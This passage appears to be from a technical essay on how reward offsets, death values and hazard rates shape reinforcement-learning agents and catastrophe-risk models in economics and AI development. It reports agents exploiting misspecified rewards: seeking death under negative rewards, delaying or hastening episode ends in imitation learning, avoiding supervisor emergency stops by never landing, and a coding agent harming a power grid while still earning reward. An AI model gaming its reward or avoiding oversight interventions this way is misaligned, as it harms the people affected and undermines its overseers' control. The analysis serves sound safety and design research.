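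The transformation is useful for proofs and algorithms. Feinberg and Huang apply it to policy iteration, a standard way of finding the best policy by repeated improvement. They show that, for a given number of states and actions, the number of rounds needed grows no faster than K log K. But a designer still has to measure the hazards to calculate μ and the new transition probabilities. The transformation also fails for the robot that can stay at its dock forever, since no finite K covers that policy. Adding a time preference of β = 0.99 limits K to 100, but a docked robot then reaches that limit without facing any danger, so the new constant of 0.99 reflects only impatience.

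## The value assigned to death

Careful work is worth 1,000 and fast work 75 only if the robot receives zero reward after death. How good or bad zero is depends on the range of the other rewards, which designers shift for many reasons. If a designer gives the robot between 0 and 1 per step, a reward of zero after death makes death the worst possible outcome. It becomes the best possible outcome if the designer instead uses rewards between −1 and 0 to make the robot hurry.

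### Adding a constant to every reward

A reward offset, c, is a constant added to the reward of every step the agent is alive. Under a constant hazard, the agent lives equally long on average whatever its policy, so the offset adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy. At γ = 0.9, the can-collecting robot's value was 16.9 if it recharged when low and 14.4 if it always searched. An offset of −5 lowers these values by 50, to −33.1 and −35.6, so recharging is still better by 2.5. Both values are now below zero, the value of death, but the robot can't do anything to die sooner.

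When an agent's actions affect its chance of death, its expected lifetime depends on its policy. With β = 1, adding c to the reward at each step changes a policy's value by c times the expected lifetime, a change of 1,000c for careful work and 50c for fast work. The two values become 1,000(1 + c) and 50(1.5 + c), which are equal at c = −925/950, or about −0.974.

| Offset c | Value of careful work | Value of fast work |
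|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 125 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 75 |
| −0.9 | 100 | 30 |
| −0.98 | 20 | 26 |
| −1.2 | −200 | 15 |
| −2 | −1,000 | −25 |

At the switching point, both policies are worth 26.3, which is the continuation value at which a single fast step breaks even. When c is below −1.5, even fast work has a negative value, and the robot does best by dying as soon as it can.

A large positive offset distorts the choice in the other direction. Suppose the robot can also idle, which earns nothing and has a hazard of 0.0005, so an idle robot survives for 2,000 steps on average. Idling is worth zero without an offset, but it is worth more than careful work once the offset c is above 1.

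Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes a choice, so the unit of reward is arbitrary. But a reward of zero should represent what a dead robot earns or costs its owner per step. If electricity costs 0.98 per step, a careful robot that earns 1 per step brings in only 0.02, and the owner is right to let it work fast. A constant offset to the rewards causes trouble when the designer adds it for another reason, such as faster learning, and forgets that the reward for death stays at zero.

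### Missing probability as death

Martin and colleagues found the same effect in AIXI and related agents. These agents use a history of actions and observations instead of a list of states, so their models need no state labelled "dead". The paper compares two ways of defining death. In the first, the agent dies when no further observation arrives, and the chance of this is the amount by which the probabilities of all possible next observations fall short of one. In the second, the environment returns one special observation forever, with a fixed reward, whatever the agent does.

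Theorem 5 shows that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the special observation's probability equals the missing probability and its reward is zero. The proof splits the expected sum of rewards into histories in which the agent is alive and histories in which it has died. The first part is the same under both definitions, and the second is a sum of zeros. An agent can therefore act as if death were worth zero even if no one explicitly assigned it that value.

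Two further theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and has an action that kills it for certain. The agent dies before it receives the reward, so the fatal action has a value of exactly zero. If no reward is negative and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that might leave the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes the fatal one (Theorem 8). Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 is enough to make the agent choose death instead of avoiding it. The behaviour doesn't change if the designer shifts the reward of the death state by the same amount.

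Both theorems cover only certain death. An agent with positive rewards may still accept some risk of death for a higher reward, as the robot does when it has little reward left to lose.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became a danger to people. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The safeguard also takes effect at the level of competence needed for self-destruction, which may have little to do with the level at which the agent becomes dangerous. If dying is easy, the agent dies before it has done any useful work, but making it harder gives the agent a reason to become more capable first.

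### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter interpret missing probability as ignorance instead of death. They take the incomplete probabilities to represent a set of complete ones, which differ in how they assign the missing probability. They define a policy's value pessimistically, as its expected return under the worst member of the set, and calculate it with the Choquet integral.

If rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same values as the death reading (their Theorem 11), because the worst way to fill the gap is with zeros forever, which is also what a dead agent receives.

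With other rewards, the two readings give different rankings. In the perilous environment, always picking the safe 1 is better under the death reading, while always picking the risky 2 is better under the pessimistic rule. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the safe reward −2 and the risky one −1. Under the death reading, the safe policy then has a value of −2 and the risky policy −1/3, so the risky policy is now better. Under the pessimistic rule, the worst reward is now −2, which gives the safe policy a value of −2 and the risky policy −5/3. The risky policy is still better by 1/3, because the subtraction lowers the worst reward by the same amount as the others.

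The ignorance reading removes the dependence on the offset. It also removes any incentive to die, since no living step can give less than the worst reward. But it makes the agent's choice depend on which rewards are possible. Suppose the perilous environment had a third action with a reward of 0. The agent would never choose it, but it would lower the worst reward to 0, which would cut the value of the risky policy from 4/3 to 2/3 and make the safe policy better.

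Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance is of little use for a robot whose hazard is estimated from repair records, because the owner knows what happened to the robots that stopped.

One could also scale up the remaining probabilities, as in AIXI's safe twin, but the agent would then ignore the danger. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies an error of this kind in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains agents to reach goals by learning which future states tend to follow an action. Suppose half of the states a surviving agent visits are goal states on either of two routes, but failure removes 60 percent of the discounted future on the second. The relative frequency of goal states is the same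 on both routes, but their true discounted totals are 0.5 and 0.2. Restoring the missing total improved both survival and success at reaching goals in simulated navigation and walking tasks where failure was common.

### Giving death a value other than zero

A designer who thinks zero is the wrong value for death can write another one into the Bellman equation. Let ψ be the value the agent receives on dying, at the point where its next step would have begun. Then

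V(s) = r(s,a) + β [h(s,a) ψ + (1−h(s,a)) E[V(s′)]].

Subtracting ψ from both sides and collecting terms gives

V(s) − ψ = r(s,a) − (1−β)ψ + β(1−h(s,a)) E[V(s′) − ψ].

This is the earlier equation for an agent whose death is worth zero, with V − ψ as the value and r − (1−β)ψ as the reward. Subtracting (1−β)ψ from every reward and setting the value of death back to zero therefore gives the same behaviour. With β = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for dying (ψ = −100) is equivalent to a bonus of 1 for every step alive.

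If the dead state gives a constant reward ρ per step forever, then ψ = ρ/(1−β) and the amount to subtract is ρ, so only the difference in reward between a living step and a dead one matters.

A death penalty can change the choice between careful and fast work. At β = 0.95 and with no penalty, careful work is worth 19.6 and fast work 21.7. With a penalty of 10, they are worth 19.4 and 19.0. The fast robot loses more because it dies sooner, so its penalty is discounted less. Any penalty above about 8.2 makes careful work the better choice.

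As β approaches 1, the equivalent bonus (1−β)|ψ| shrinks to zero. If β = 1 and the robot is certain to die eventually, every policy incurs the full penalty exactly once. With a penalty of 10, careful work is worth 990 and fast work is worth 65. With a penalty of a million, they are worth −999,000 and −999,925. The difference is 925 in both cases, so the size of the penalty can't affect behaviour, and a designer can't make a reckless robot more careful by increasing it.

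The result holds only if death is certain. The robot with a perfectly safe charging dock earns 75 if it keeps going out and 0 if it stays forever. With a death penalty of 100, going out is worth −25, so the robot stays at the dock.

The value of death can also be positive, for example when the owner replaces a broken robot at once. If a replacement costs K, each death costs the owner K, no matter how much the robot would still have earned. Careful work then earns an average of 1 − 0.001K per step, and fast work earns 1.5 − 0.02K. The two are equal at K = 26.3, the same break-even point as before. If a replacement costs less than that, fast work is the better policy, even though each robot lasts only 50 steps on average.

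A penalty followed by a restart works the same way. In *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026), a simulated agent loses 20 points when its physical condition or its sense of belonging runs out, then restarts from its initial state. If the score covers the whole simulation, including the restarts, each death lowers it by 20 points, so the penalty matters even without time preference.

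### When only some deaths carry the penalty

A one-off penalty K also matters if it applies only to some kinds of death. The expected penalty is then K times the probability that the agent dies in one of those ways, and that probability can differ between policies.

Suppose every robot has a 0.001 chance per step of wearing out, which carries no penalty, and fast work adds a 0.019 chance per step of a crash, which carries a penalty of K. All careful robots eventually wear out, as do 5 percent of fast robots, while the other 95 percent of fast robots crash. If fast work earns a reward of 24 per step instead of 1.5, it is worth 1,200 without the penalty, which is more than careful work. The penalty reduces that value to 1,200 − 0.95K, so careful work is better when K is above about 211.

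Many trained robots are penalized for only some deaths if one reads γ as a survival probability. Suppose that β = 1, that γ = 0.99 covers the deaths the simulator leaves out, and that a simulated fall carries a penalty of 100. The deaths covered by γ carry no penalty, so penalizing falls has the same effect as a survival bonus of (1−γ) × 100 = 1 per step. If those deaths also carried a penalty of 100, the penalty would have no effect.

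Penalizing one kind of death gives the agent a reason to seek another. A robot that can only work fast, with a reward of 1.5 per step and a penalty of 200 for a crash, has an expected return of 75 − 190 = −115. If it can switch itself off without penalty, it should do so immediately.

The agent may also choose not to try. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of dead ends, with a reward of 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash, plus small rewards for movement. Ignoring the movement rewards and minor collisions, an attempt that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash is worth 1,000p − 500. If not trying earns nothing, an attempt is worth making only when p is above one half. A larger crash penalty would raise that threshold.

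Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study runs that end when a human supervisor presses an emergency stop. The learner gets −1 for a stop and 0 for everything else. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor stops the craft if it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which only tries to avoid stops, learned to stay away from the ground. This avoids the penalty entirely, and landing earns no extra reward. Pronovost and colleagues get the craft to land by also keeping the learner's policy close to an earlier one that already encoded some knowledge of the task.

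### Survival bonuses in robot training

People who train walking robots usually solve this problem by adding a positive offset to the reward. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) trains a small four-legged robot to climb, leap and crawl. The basic reward is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, so it is negative when the robot slides backwards. The method also treats a broken constraint, such as a knee hitting the ground, as a chance that the run ends. With negative rewards, breaking a constraint would then benefit the robot by reducing its expected future losses. To prevent this, the method adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and sets any total still below zero to zero.

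No living step is then worth less than death, which is the condition in Theorem 7. Unlike an offset, the cut-off at zero also erases differences, so a robot moving backwards at a speed of 0.5 gets the same reward as one moving backwards at 2. The bonus also rewards standing still. A robot that walks at a speed of 0.5 gets 1 per step and one that stands gets 0.5, so without any other discounting, standing would be just as good as walking if it halved the hazard. This doesn't seem to have held the robot back in practice, since the real one climbed a step 1.5 times its own height in 85 percent of tries.

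Current humanoid robots use the same device. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, train walking for the Atlas and Unitree G1 humanoids and add a constant positive reward at each step, both to discourage runs from ending early and to keep the total reward positive. Part of the remaining reward measures how closely the robot follows recorded human motion. For an error e, scaled by how much the recorded motion itself varies, each part of this reward is proportional to

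5 e^(−e/10) − e²,

where the first e is the base of natural logarithms and the others are the error. The formula gives 5 for a perfect match, falls to zero at an error of about 2, and gives −5.3 at an error of 3. A robot at the start of training follows the motion badly, so without the bonus it could collect negative rewards at most steps, and the quickest way to stop them would be to fall over.

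### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the designer may not know where zero falls among the rewards, because the program learns the reward from an expert's demonstrations. In the most common version, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward rises with D. One popular formula, −log(1−D), is never negative, and another, log(D), is never positive.

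Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that these methods implicitly give zero reward after a run ends. The positive formula therefore rewards staying alive, whatever the discriminator has learned. To show how strong this effect is, they fixed D at 0.5, so that the learner received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. On a simulated hopping robot, whose runs end when it falls into a bad pose, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score. Part of the apparent success of imitation on such tasks may therefore come from the positive offset in the reward.

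The same offset is harmful when the task is to finish. In a small example from the paper, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The two correct moves earn rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48, and going back from 2 to 1 earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before finishing is worth 1.06, so the learner delays reaching the goal.

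Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias and work out when it appears. Suppose each expert-like step earns R and any other step earns nothing. A learner that avoids the last step gives up R now, but can then alternate between right and wrong moves to earn R at every second step. The discounted total is γR/(1−γ²), which is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50R.

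Negative rewards cause the opposite fault, termination bias, in which the learner ends the run as fast as it can. In an example from *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), every state gives a reward of −10 except the successful end, which gives 0. A human demonstration passes through four states before succeeding, for a total of −40. A slower success totals −60. A run that fails in its third state totals −30, the highest of the three, so the learner learns to fail. If failure instead continued to give −10 per step, the failed run's total would fall below the slower success's after four more steps.

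Jena and colleagues tested positive and negative rewards on five small grid tasks. With positive rewards, the learner almost never finished, succeeding 3 percent of the time on the easiest task and never on the other four. With negative rewards, it succeeded every time on the two tasks that could end only in success, and 83 to 93 percent of the time on the three that could also end in failure, for instance in lava.

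Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias by also learning a reward for the steps after a run ends. If that reward is ρ per step, an ending is worth ρ/(1−γ), the same rule as for ψ. With this change, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for and push blocks from human demonstrations, where the positive formula alone had failed completely. But all endings share one learned value. In one of the grid tasks, the run ends when the learner opens any of four doors, and only the red one counts as success. Because the expert's runs always end at the red door, the method learns to assign a high value to any ending. In Jena and colleagues' version of the method, the learner succeeded 26 percent of the time, about the same as picking a door at random.

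Jena and colleagues prefer the reward log(D) − log(1−D), which can be positive or negative. It did best or tied for best on all five tasks, with success rates of 91 to 100 percent. Death is still worth zero under this formula, so whether the learner gets more reward by surviving or dying depends on how well it is doing. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticized the formula for that reason. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the learner, so most rewards are negative, and the learner may find a way to end the run before it learns to imitate. The grid tasks reward finishing, so they test this objection less severely than a task in which a robot has to stay upright would.

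### Three prices for the same death

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, varied the value of death directly. Their simulated agents live on a grid of 25 squares with food in two opposite corners. An agent uses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 units from each meal, and dies when its energy reaches zero.

One type of agent follows active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions to keep a quantity called expected free energy low. This quantity rises when the agent expects to leave its preferred states or to make uninformative observations. The penalty for being dead is a separate number, which the paper describes as "the price the agent pays for dying". A second number sets how strictly the agent follows its ranking of actions. At low settings, it often picks lower-ranked ones.

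When the penalty for dying was zero, agents at low and moderate settings ranked being nearly dead above being well fed, so the calculation rewarded them for starving. With a penalty of 100, they no longer sought death, and they explored more when they had more energy. With a penalty of 1,382, they lived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid and hardly varied their behaviour.

The highest penalty for death is the one consistent with the rest of the model. The agent's preferences give death a probability of one in a million, which corresponds to a penalty of 13.8 per step, or about 1,382 in total (13.8/(1−0.99)). By the same formula, a total penalty of 100 corresponds to only 1 per step. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote nevertheless used 100 in their main experiments because it let the agents both survive and explore. They set the penalty according to the behaviour it produced, as robot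 designers do with survival bonuses.

The other type of agent does not need a value assigned to death. It maximizes the variety of its future actions, so each step it is alive is worth zero or more. A dead agent has only one action left, so it scores zero. These agents roamed widely when well fed and headed for food when their energy ran low.

The value assigned to death made almost no difference to active-inference agents that nearly always took their top-ranked action. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that for these agents the value shifts every action's score by nearly the same amount, much as a one-off penalty for dying does when β = 1.

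## Catastrophe as the end of all value or as a lasting loss

A designer who chooses a value for death also has to decide whose losses it should cover. Suppose an act gives an agent a reward of 0.5 now and carries a 0.001 chance of disaster, and the agent's continuation value is 100. If the disaster only ends the agent's rewards, the expected loss is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the act is worth taking. If the disaster also leaves other people with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,100 = 1.1, and the agent should refuse. The agent should refuse whenever the loss to others exceeds 400.

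An agent whose rewards leave out the loss to others performs the act in both cases. If it also survives the disaster and keeps earning reward, it loses nothing, so it performs the act for any positive reward, however high the risk. Marklund and colleagues describe an example, a coding agent that harms an energy grid and goes on collecting reward. No choice of γ fixes this, because γ only weights rewards that the agent receives.

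The designer can add the loss to the rewards, but the agent's discount factor may then shrink it. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, and after the disaster other people lose 1 per step forever. They discount only for time preference, with β = 0.999, so their loss is worth 1/(1−0.999) = 1,000. The agent also has a hazard of about 0.009 per step, so its γ is 0.999 × 0.991 = 0.99. If the designer enters the loss as −1 at every step after the disaster and discounts it at 0.99, it is worth only 100. The expected loss from the act is then 0.2, and the agent chooses it.

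The loss continues after the agent is gone, so the agent's mortality is no reason to discount it. The designer should enter the whole 1,000 as a single penalty at the moment of the disaster. A disaster the agent might cause t steps from now then has weight γ^t, which is right because the agent must survive until then to cause it.

### Doomsday in a pollution model

Environmental economists have worked for decades on the distinction between a catastrophe that ends all value and one that causes a lasting loss. Their models usually have a planner who acts for a whole society and faces a danger such as the collapse of a fishery or an abrupt change in the climate. In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) ask how much a society should consume and pollute when pollution can raise the risk of an irreversible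 catastrophe.

Tsur and Zemel (2005), in *Welfare Measurement under Threats of Environmental Catastrophes*, define the damage from a catastrophe as the value of the future just before it minus the value just after. A "doomsday" event ends all economic activity, so the value afterwards is zero and the damage is the entire value of the future just before the event. The society is then in the same position as the mortal robot, and a constant hazard rate h only raises its discount rate from ρ, its rate of time preference, to ρ + h.

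A small model from de Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, makes the consequences easy to calculate. With some invented numbers, emissions of E per year bring a benefit of E − E²/2. They add to a stock of pollution, P, a tenth of which decays each year. The stock causes damage of dP²/2 per year, with d = 0.01, and ρ is 0.05. Without any risk of catastrophe, the best long-run stock solves

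0.15 − 0.025P = 0,

which gives P = 6. The left-hand side measures the net gain from letting the stock grow a little. A constant risk of doomsday adds a term:

0.15 − 0.025P + h(1 − 0.1P) = 0.

At a stock of 6 the new term is positive, so the planner now pollutes more. With h = 0.05, the stock settles at 6.67. The planner cannot change the hazard, and a clean environment is worth less because society may not survive to enjoy it.

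If pollution raises the hazard, the planner also has a reason to cut it. Its strength is the slope of the hazard times the value that doomsday would destroy. If the hazard is proportional to the stock and reaches 0.05 at a stock of 6, the two effects happen to cancel exactly, and the long-run stock is 6, the same as without risk. If the hazard is instead proportional to the square of the stock and still reaches 0.05 at 6, it is steeper there, and the stock settles at about 5.1. De Zeeuw and Zemel report that Clarke and Reed, and later authors, found the same ambiguity.

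The doomsday model also has the awkward implication that doomsday destroys less value in a dirtier world. In the example, a world that keeps its stock at 6 is worth 4.8, while one that keeps it at 8 is worth 3.2. Above a stock of 10, the value is negative, so doomsday would be an improvement, just as death is for an agent with negative rewards.

### A shift to a worse regime

In de Zeeuw and Zemel's own version, life goes on after the catastrophe. At a random time, the damage coefficient d jumps to a higher value and stays there. Suppose it goes from 0.01 to 0.035. After the jump, the planner cuts emissions and the stock moves towards 3, closing the gap at a rate of 0.2 per year. Before the jump, under a constant hazard, the best long-run stock solves

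0.15 − 0.025P − 0.2h(P − 3) = 0.

The last term pulls the stock down towards 3, more strongly as the hazard rises. With h = 0.05, the stock settles at 5.14. The planner still can't prevent the event, but has a reason to leave less pollution, because any that is around when the event happens will do three and a half times as much damage from then on.

If the hazard rises with the stock, the planner can also make the event less likely, which calls for further cuts. The long-run stocks in the example are as follows.

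| Event | No risk | Constant hazard of 0.05 | Hazard proportional to the stock, 0.05 at a stock of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday | 6 | 6.67 | 6 |
| Shift to higher damage | 6 | 5.14 | 4.67 |

If the hazard rises steeply enough with the stock of pollution, the planner keeps the stock lower before the shift than after it, because afterwards there is no shift left to prevent. In the example, this happens if the hazard is 0.01 at a stock of 3 and rises at that point by more than 0.04 per unit of stock.

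De Zeeuw and Zemel show that a very bad regime shift has the opposite effect to doomsday. As the damage coefficient after the shift grows without limit, the best stock before the shift falls to zero, even under a constant hazard. At any positive stock, the value after the shift falls far below zero, whereas the value after doomsday is always zero. Setting the value of a terrible future to zero therefore makes the planner less careful than giving that future a very high damage coefficient.

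If a catastrophe causes a lasting loss, the planner can also adapt to it, for example by building higher dikes before the sea rises. De Zeeuw and Zemel let the planner pay in advance to lower the later damage coefficient. If the price is moderate, the planner waits until the pollution stock reaches a certain level and then pays. Having this option raises emissions even before the planner uses it. If the catastrophe ended all value, the investment would be worthless because there would be no later damage to reduce.

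A lasting loss can be worth accepting. If the shift happens as soon as the stock crosses a known threshold, the planner must either stay below it forever or cross it. In the example, crossing is better if the threshold is below about 1.7, because staying below it would hold emissions to less than a third of their risk-free level.

Research on fisheries shows a similar contrast between total collapse and partial loss. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) summarizes a 1988 model by Reed, in which the whole ecosystem may collapse, and a 2011 model by Polasky and colleagues, in which the fish only reproduce more slowly after the event. The threat of collapse can make the best harvest smaller or larger, while the threat of slower reproduction always makes it smaller. But the review also describes a model with a fixed tipping point instead of a random hazard, where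 the threat doesn't lead to more cautious harvesting. The effect on harvesting therefore depends on how the model represents the danger as well as on what happens after the event.

De Zeeuw and Zemel model the catastrophe as a jump in a single damage coefficient, which they call a gross simplification for systems whose underlying dynamics change. They also assume a planner who knows the hazard exactly and controls all emissions.

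### Events that recur and losses without a date

Some catastrophes, such as severe hurricanes and forest fires, can recur. Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *The management of fragile resources*, compare them with events that happen only once. In their example, a society divides a fixed income between consumption and reducing its emissions. Pollution does harm only by raising the hazard of a catastrophe, by 0.01 per year for each unit in the stock of pollution. If the society spends nothing on reducing emissions, the stock settles at 20.

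Every event brings a one-off penalty. The first kind also cuts income to 5 percent of its normal level forever. After the second kind, regulators never again let the stock rise above its level at the time of the event. The third kind brings only the penalty, but it can recur. Their formulas give these results:

| Event | Smallest penalty that justifies any reduction | Long-run stock with a penalty of 1,000 |
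|---|---|---|
| Income falls to 5 percent forever | 0 | 3.7 |
| Pollution may not rise again | 660 | 8.0 |
| Penalty only, can recur | 11 | 2.5 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the recurring event leads to the cleanest world, although each occurrence leaves income untouched. One reason is that the society may have to pay the penalty many times. Another is that the hazard no longer makes the society impatient. If u is the utility per year in a steady state, the value of that state is

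(u − h × penalty)/ρ.

The hazard appears here as an ongoing loss, and the discount rate is ρ alone. A hazard belongs in the discount rate only if the event ends the stream of value the planner is adding up.

Under a constant hazard, a penalty of any size has no effect on the society's choice in any of the three cases, because the society can't change how often it incurs the penalty. In the regime-shift model, a constant hazard still leads to caution because the stock of pollution determines how much damage follows. An act can therefore matter by changing either the probability of a catastrophe or the size of the loss.

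All these models discount the loss by the time until it happens. At 3 percent a year, a catastrophe a hundred years away counts for only 5 percent of its full weight, so postponing it is nearly as good as preventing it. Michielsen (2013), in *Environmental catastrophes under time-inconsistent preferences*, gives the loss a weight that doesn't depend on its date. Each generation's welfare is

discounted utility − ξ × P(the catastrophe ever happens),

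where ξ measures how much the generation cares about preventing it. Michielsen argues that this suits losses such as the extinction of a species, which people may regret regardless of when it happens.

The drawback is that generations disagree. Suppose an emission would give the second generation 8 units of utility and raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.05, and the loss from a catastrophe is ξ = 100. The expected loss is then 5. The first generation discounts the second's utility by half, so it counts a benefit of 4 and wants the second generation to refrain, but the second generation counts all 8 and emits. In Michielsen's model with an abundant pollutant, this disagreement can make the catastrophe a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each generation expects its successors to pollute anyway and concludes that its own restraint would be wasted.

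### Who controls the hazard

When pollution raises the hazard, a planner can take that into account, but individual households and firms have little reason to. Suppose an act gains one household 0.5 and adds 0.00001 to the probability of a disaster in which each of 1,000 households would lose 100. The expected loss is 0.001 for the household that acts and 1 for all the households together. Every household therefore acts, although they would all be better off if none did.

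Tsur and Zemel model this problem in a growing economy in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2009. Firms can buy clean energy at a fixed price or fossil energy at a cost that rises with the amount produced. Fossil energy is cheaper only up to a certain amount, so firms use no more than that. Its use adds to a stock of greenhouse gases, Q, that decays slowly. The hazard h(Q) is zero when Q is zero and rises with Q.

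If the catastrophe happens, consumption drops to a fixed level and then grows at the same rate as the economy did before. The loss is lasting, but nothing people do beforehand can change what follows. The value of life after the event is therefore a constant, and the modeller can subtract it from the objective, as with ψ. This leaves a doomsday problem with an effective rate of time preference of ρ + h(Q).

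In an unregulated market, people react to the hazard without trying to reduce it. They save less because the future is less certain. As the economy grows, its demand for energy pushes fossil use up to the ceiling, where it stays. The stock of gases then approaches its maximum, and so does the hazard, which we can call h_max. In the long run, the return on capital equals

ρ + h_max + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer.

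A planner ends emissions within a finite time. The cost of replacing fossil energy is limited because fossil energy use can't exceed the ceiling. But the loss from a catastrophe grows with the economy, so the benefit of a lower hazard grows too. Eventually this benefit exceeds the cost of replacing even the cheapest fossil energy. After emissions stop, Q and the hazard fall towards zero. The long-run return on capital is then only ρ + ηg, so the society accumulates more capital than in the unregulated market.

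A tax on emissions closes the gap between the two outcomes. The tax at each moment equals the cost to society of the extra hazard that one more unit of emissions will cause. In the long run, the optimal tax would rise at a rate of ηg. With η = 2 and growth of 2 percent, it would rise 4 percent a year and double about every 17 years. Once the tax makes even the cheapest fossil energy more expensive than clean energy, firms stop using fossil energy.

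Tsur and Zemel contrast their hazard with the constant extinction rate in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. A constant rate only makes the planner more impatient, so it gives no reason for a tax.

The result requires growth. Without it, the same kind of tax reduces emissions but doesn't end them, because the amount at stake stays the same. The authors also expect the result to depend on the fixed price of clean energy and on a growth rate that policy can't affect. Since h(0) = 0, their planner can eliminate the danger. If some hazard remained under every policy, some extra impatience would remain even in the long run.

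A single planner is a strong assumption for climate policy. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies regions that can join or leave a coalition to limit emissions. Above a certain temperature, the climate may tip into a state with permanently higher damage, and the hazard rises with further warming. As in de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, the threat gives regions a reason to cut emissions. But it also makes staying outside the coalition more attractive, since outsiders benefit from the members' cuts. In the simulations, the second effect is larger, so the threat of tipping shrinks the coalition and raises total emissions.

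### Controllable hazards from new technology

Recent work applies these ideas to advanced technology, especially AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop their AI systems, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them.

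Suppose the hazard is a constant h whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Both firms' profits grow by 30 percent a year if they race and by 20 percent if they keep pace with safety. The firms discount at 35 percent a year. Measured in years of current profit, racing is worth 1/(0.35 − 0.30 + h) to each firm, and keeping pace is worth 1/(0.35 − 0.20), or about 6.7. Racing is better for both firms whenever h is below 10 percent a year.

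Fudenberg and Koh prove that below this cutoff, firms that start level with safety won't keep pace with it forever if their choices depend only on current positions. Somewhat above the cutoff, firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. Racing remains stable up to a second, higher cutoff because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival.

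The firms tolerate so much risk partly because the model includes only their own profits. At a hazard of 5 percent, racing is worth 10 years of profit to each firm. Suppose a disaster also costs each firm a fixed sum, for instance because courts make it compensate the public. The expected discounted cost of racing is then 0.05/(0.35 + 0.05), or one eighth, of that sum. Keeping pace becomes the better choice for both firms once the sum exceeds about 27 years of current profit. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that firms would hold back more easily if they considered social losses.

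For a catastrophe that hits all of humanity, the choice between the two models depends on whether anyone survives. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) count both human extinction and survival in an irreversibly and drastically worse state as existential risks. The doomsday model fits extinction if human welfare is all that counts. If people survive in a worse state, they still bear the loss, so measures that improve their condition have value even if they don't change the hazard.

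*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) focuses on catastrophes that end human welfare completely. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity has to pass through a 100-year stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and is safe afterwards, its chance of surviving is e^(−1), or 37 percent. If technology develops twice as fast, the stage lasts only 50 years and the chance rises to 61 percent. But if the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast technology develops.

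*Existential Risk and Growth* also lets a planner give up consumption for safety. As in Tsur and Zemel's growing economy, a richer society is willing to sacrifice more, so the hazard may first rise and then fall. The paper's 2025 version concludes that risk is typically lowest at a positive rate of technological growth.

The argument for speed is weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology, because running a risky experiment sooner doesn't make it safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes both kinds of danger in a model of AI development. "State risk" builds up with the time spent at each level of capability, while "step risk" depends only on how far capability advances. Slower development therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless developers use the extra time for safety research, which reduces both.

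Under the paper's main estimate, about eight months of safety research at a reference level of effort would halve all later hazards. The paper gets this estimate by fitting its model to a judgment about risk. A society that has never suffered such a catastrophe can't estimate the hazard from past ones, much as an agent can't learn its own hazard from a single life.

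## What preventing a catastrophe is worth under a constant hazard

Assuming that a society faces the same hazard every year determines the value of a year of safety, even if the size of the hazard is unknown. A designer who treats a constant γ as an agent's survival probability makes the same assumption about the agent.

### One step of safety

Suppose an agent earns v at every step and faces a constant hazard h, with no time preference. Its value is V = v/h. At each step it collects v and then keeps its continuation value with probability 1−h:

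V = v + (1−h)V.

If someone removes the hazard for this step only, the agent keeps V for certain, and its value rises to v + V. The gain is

hV = h × v/h = v,

which is one step's reward, however large the hazard.

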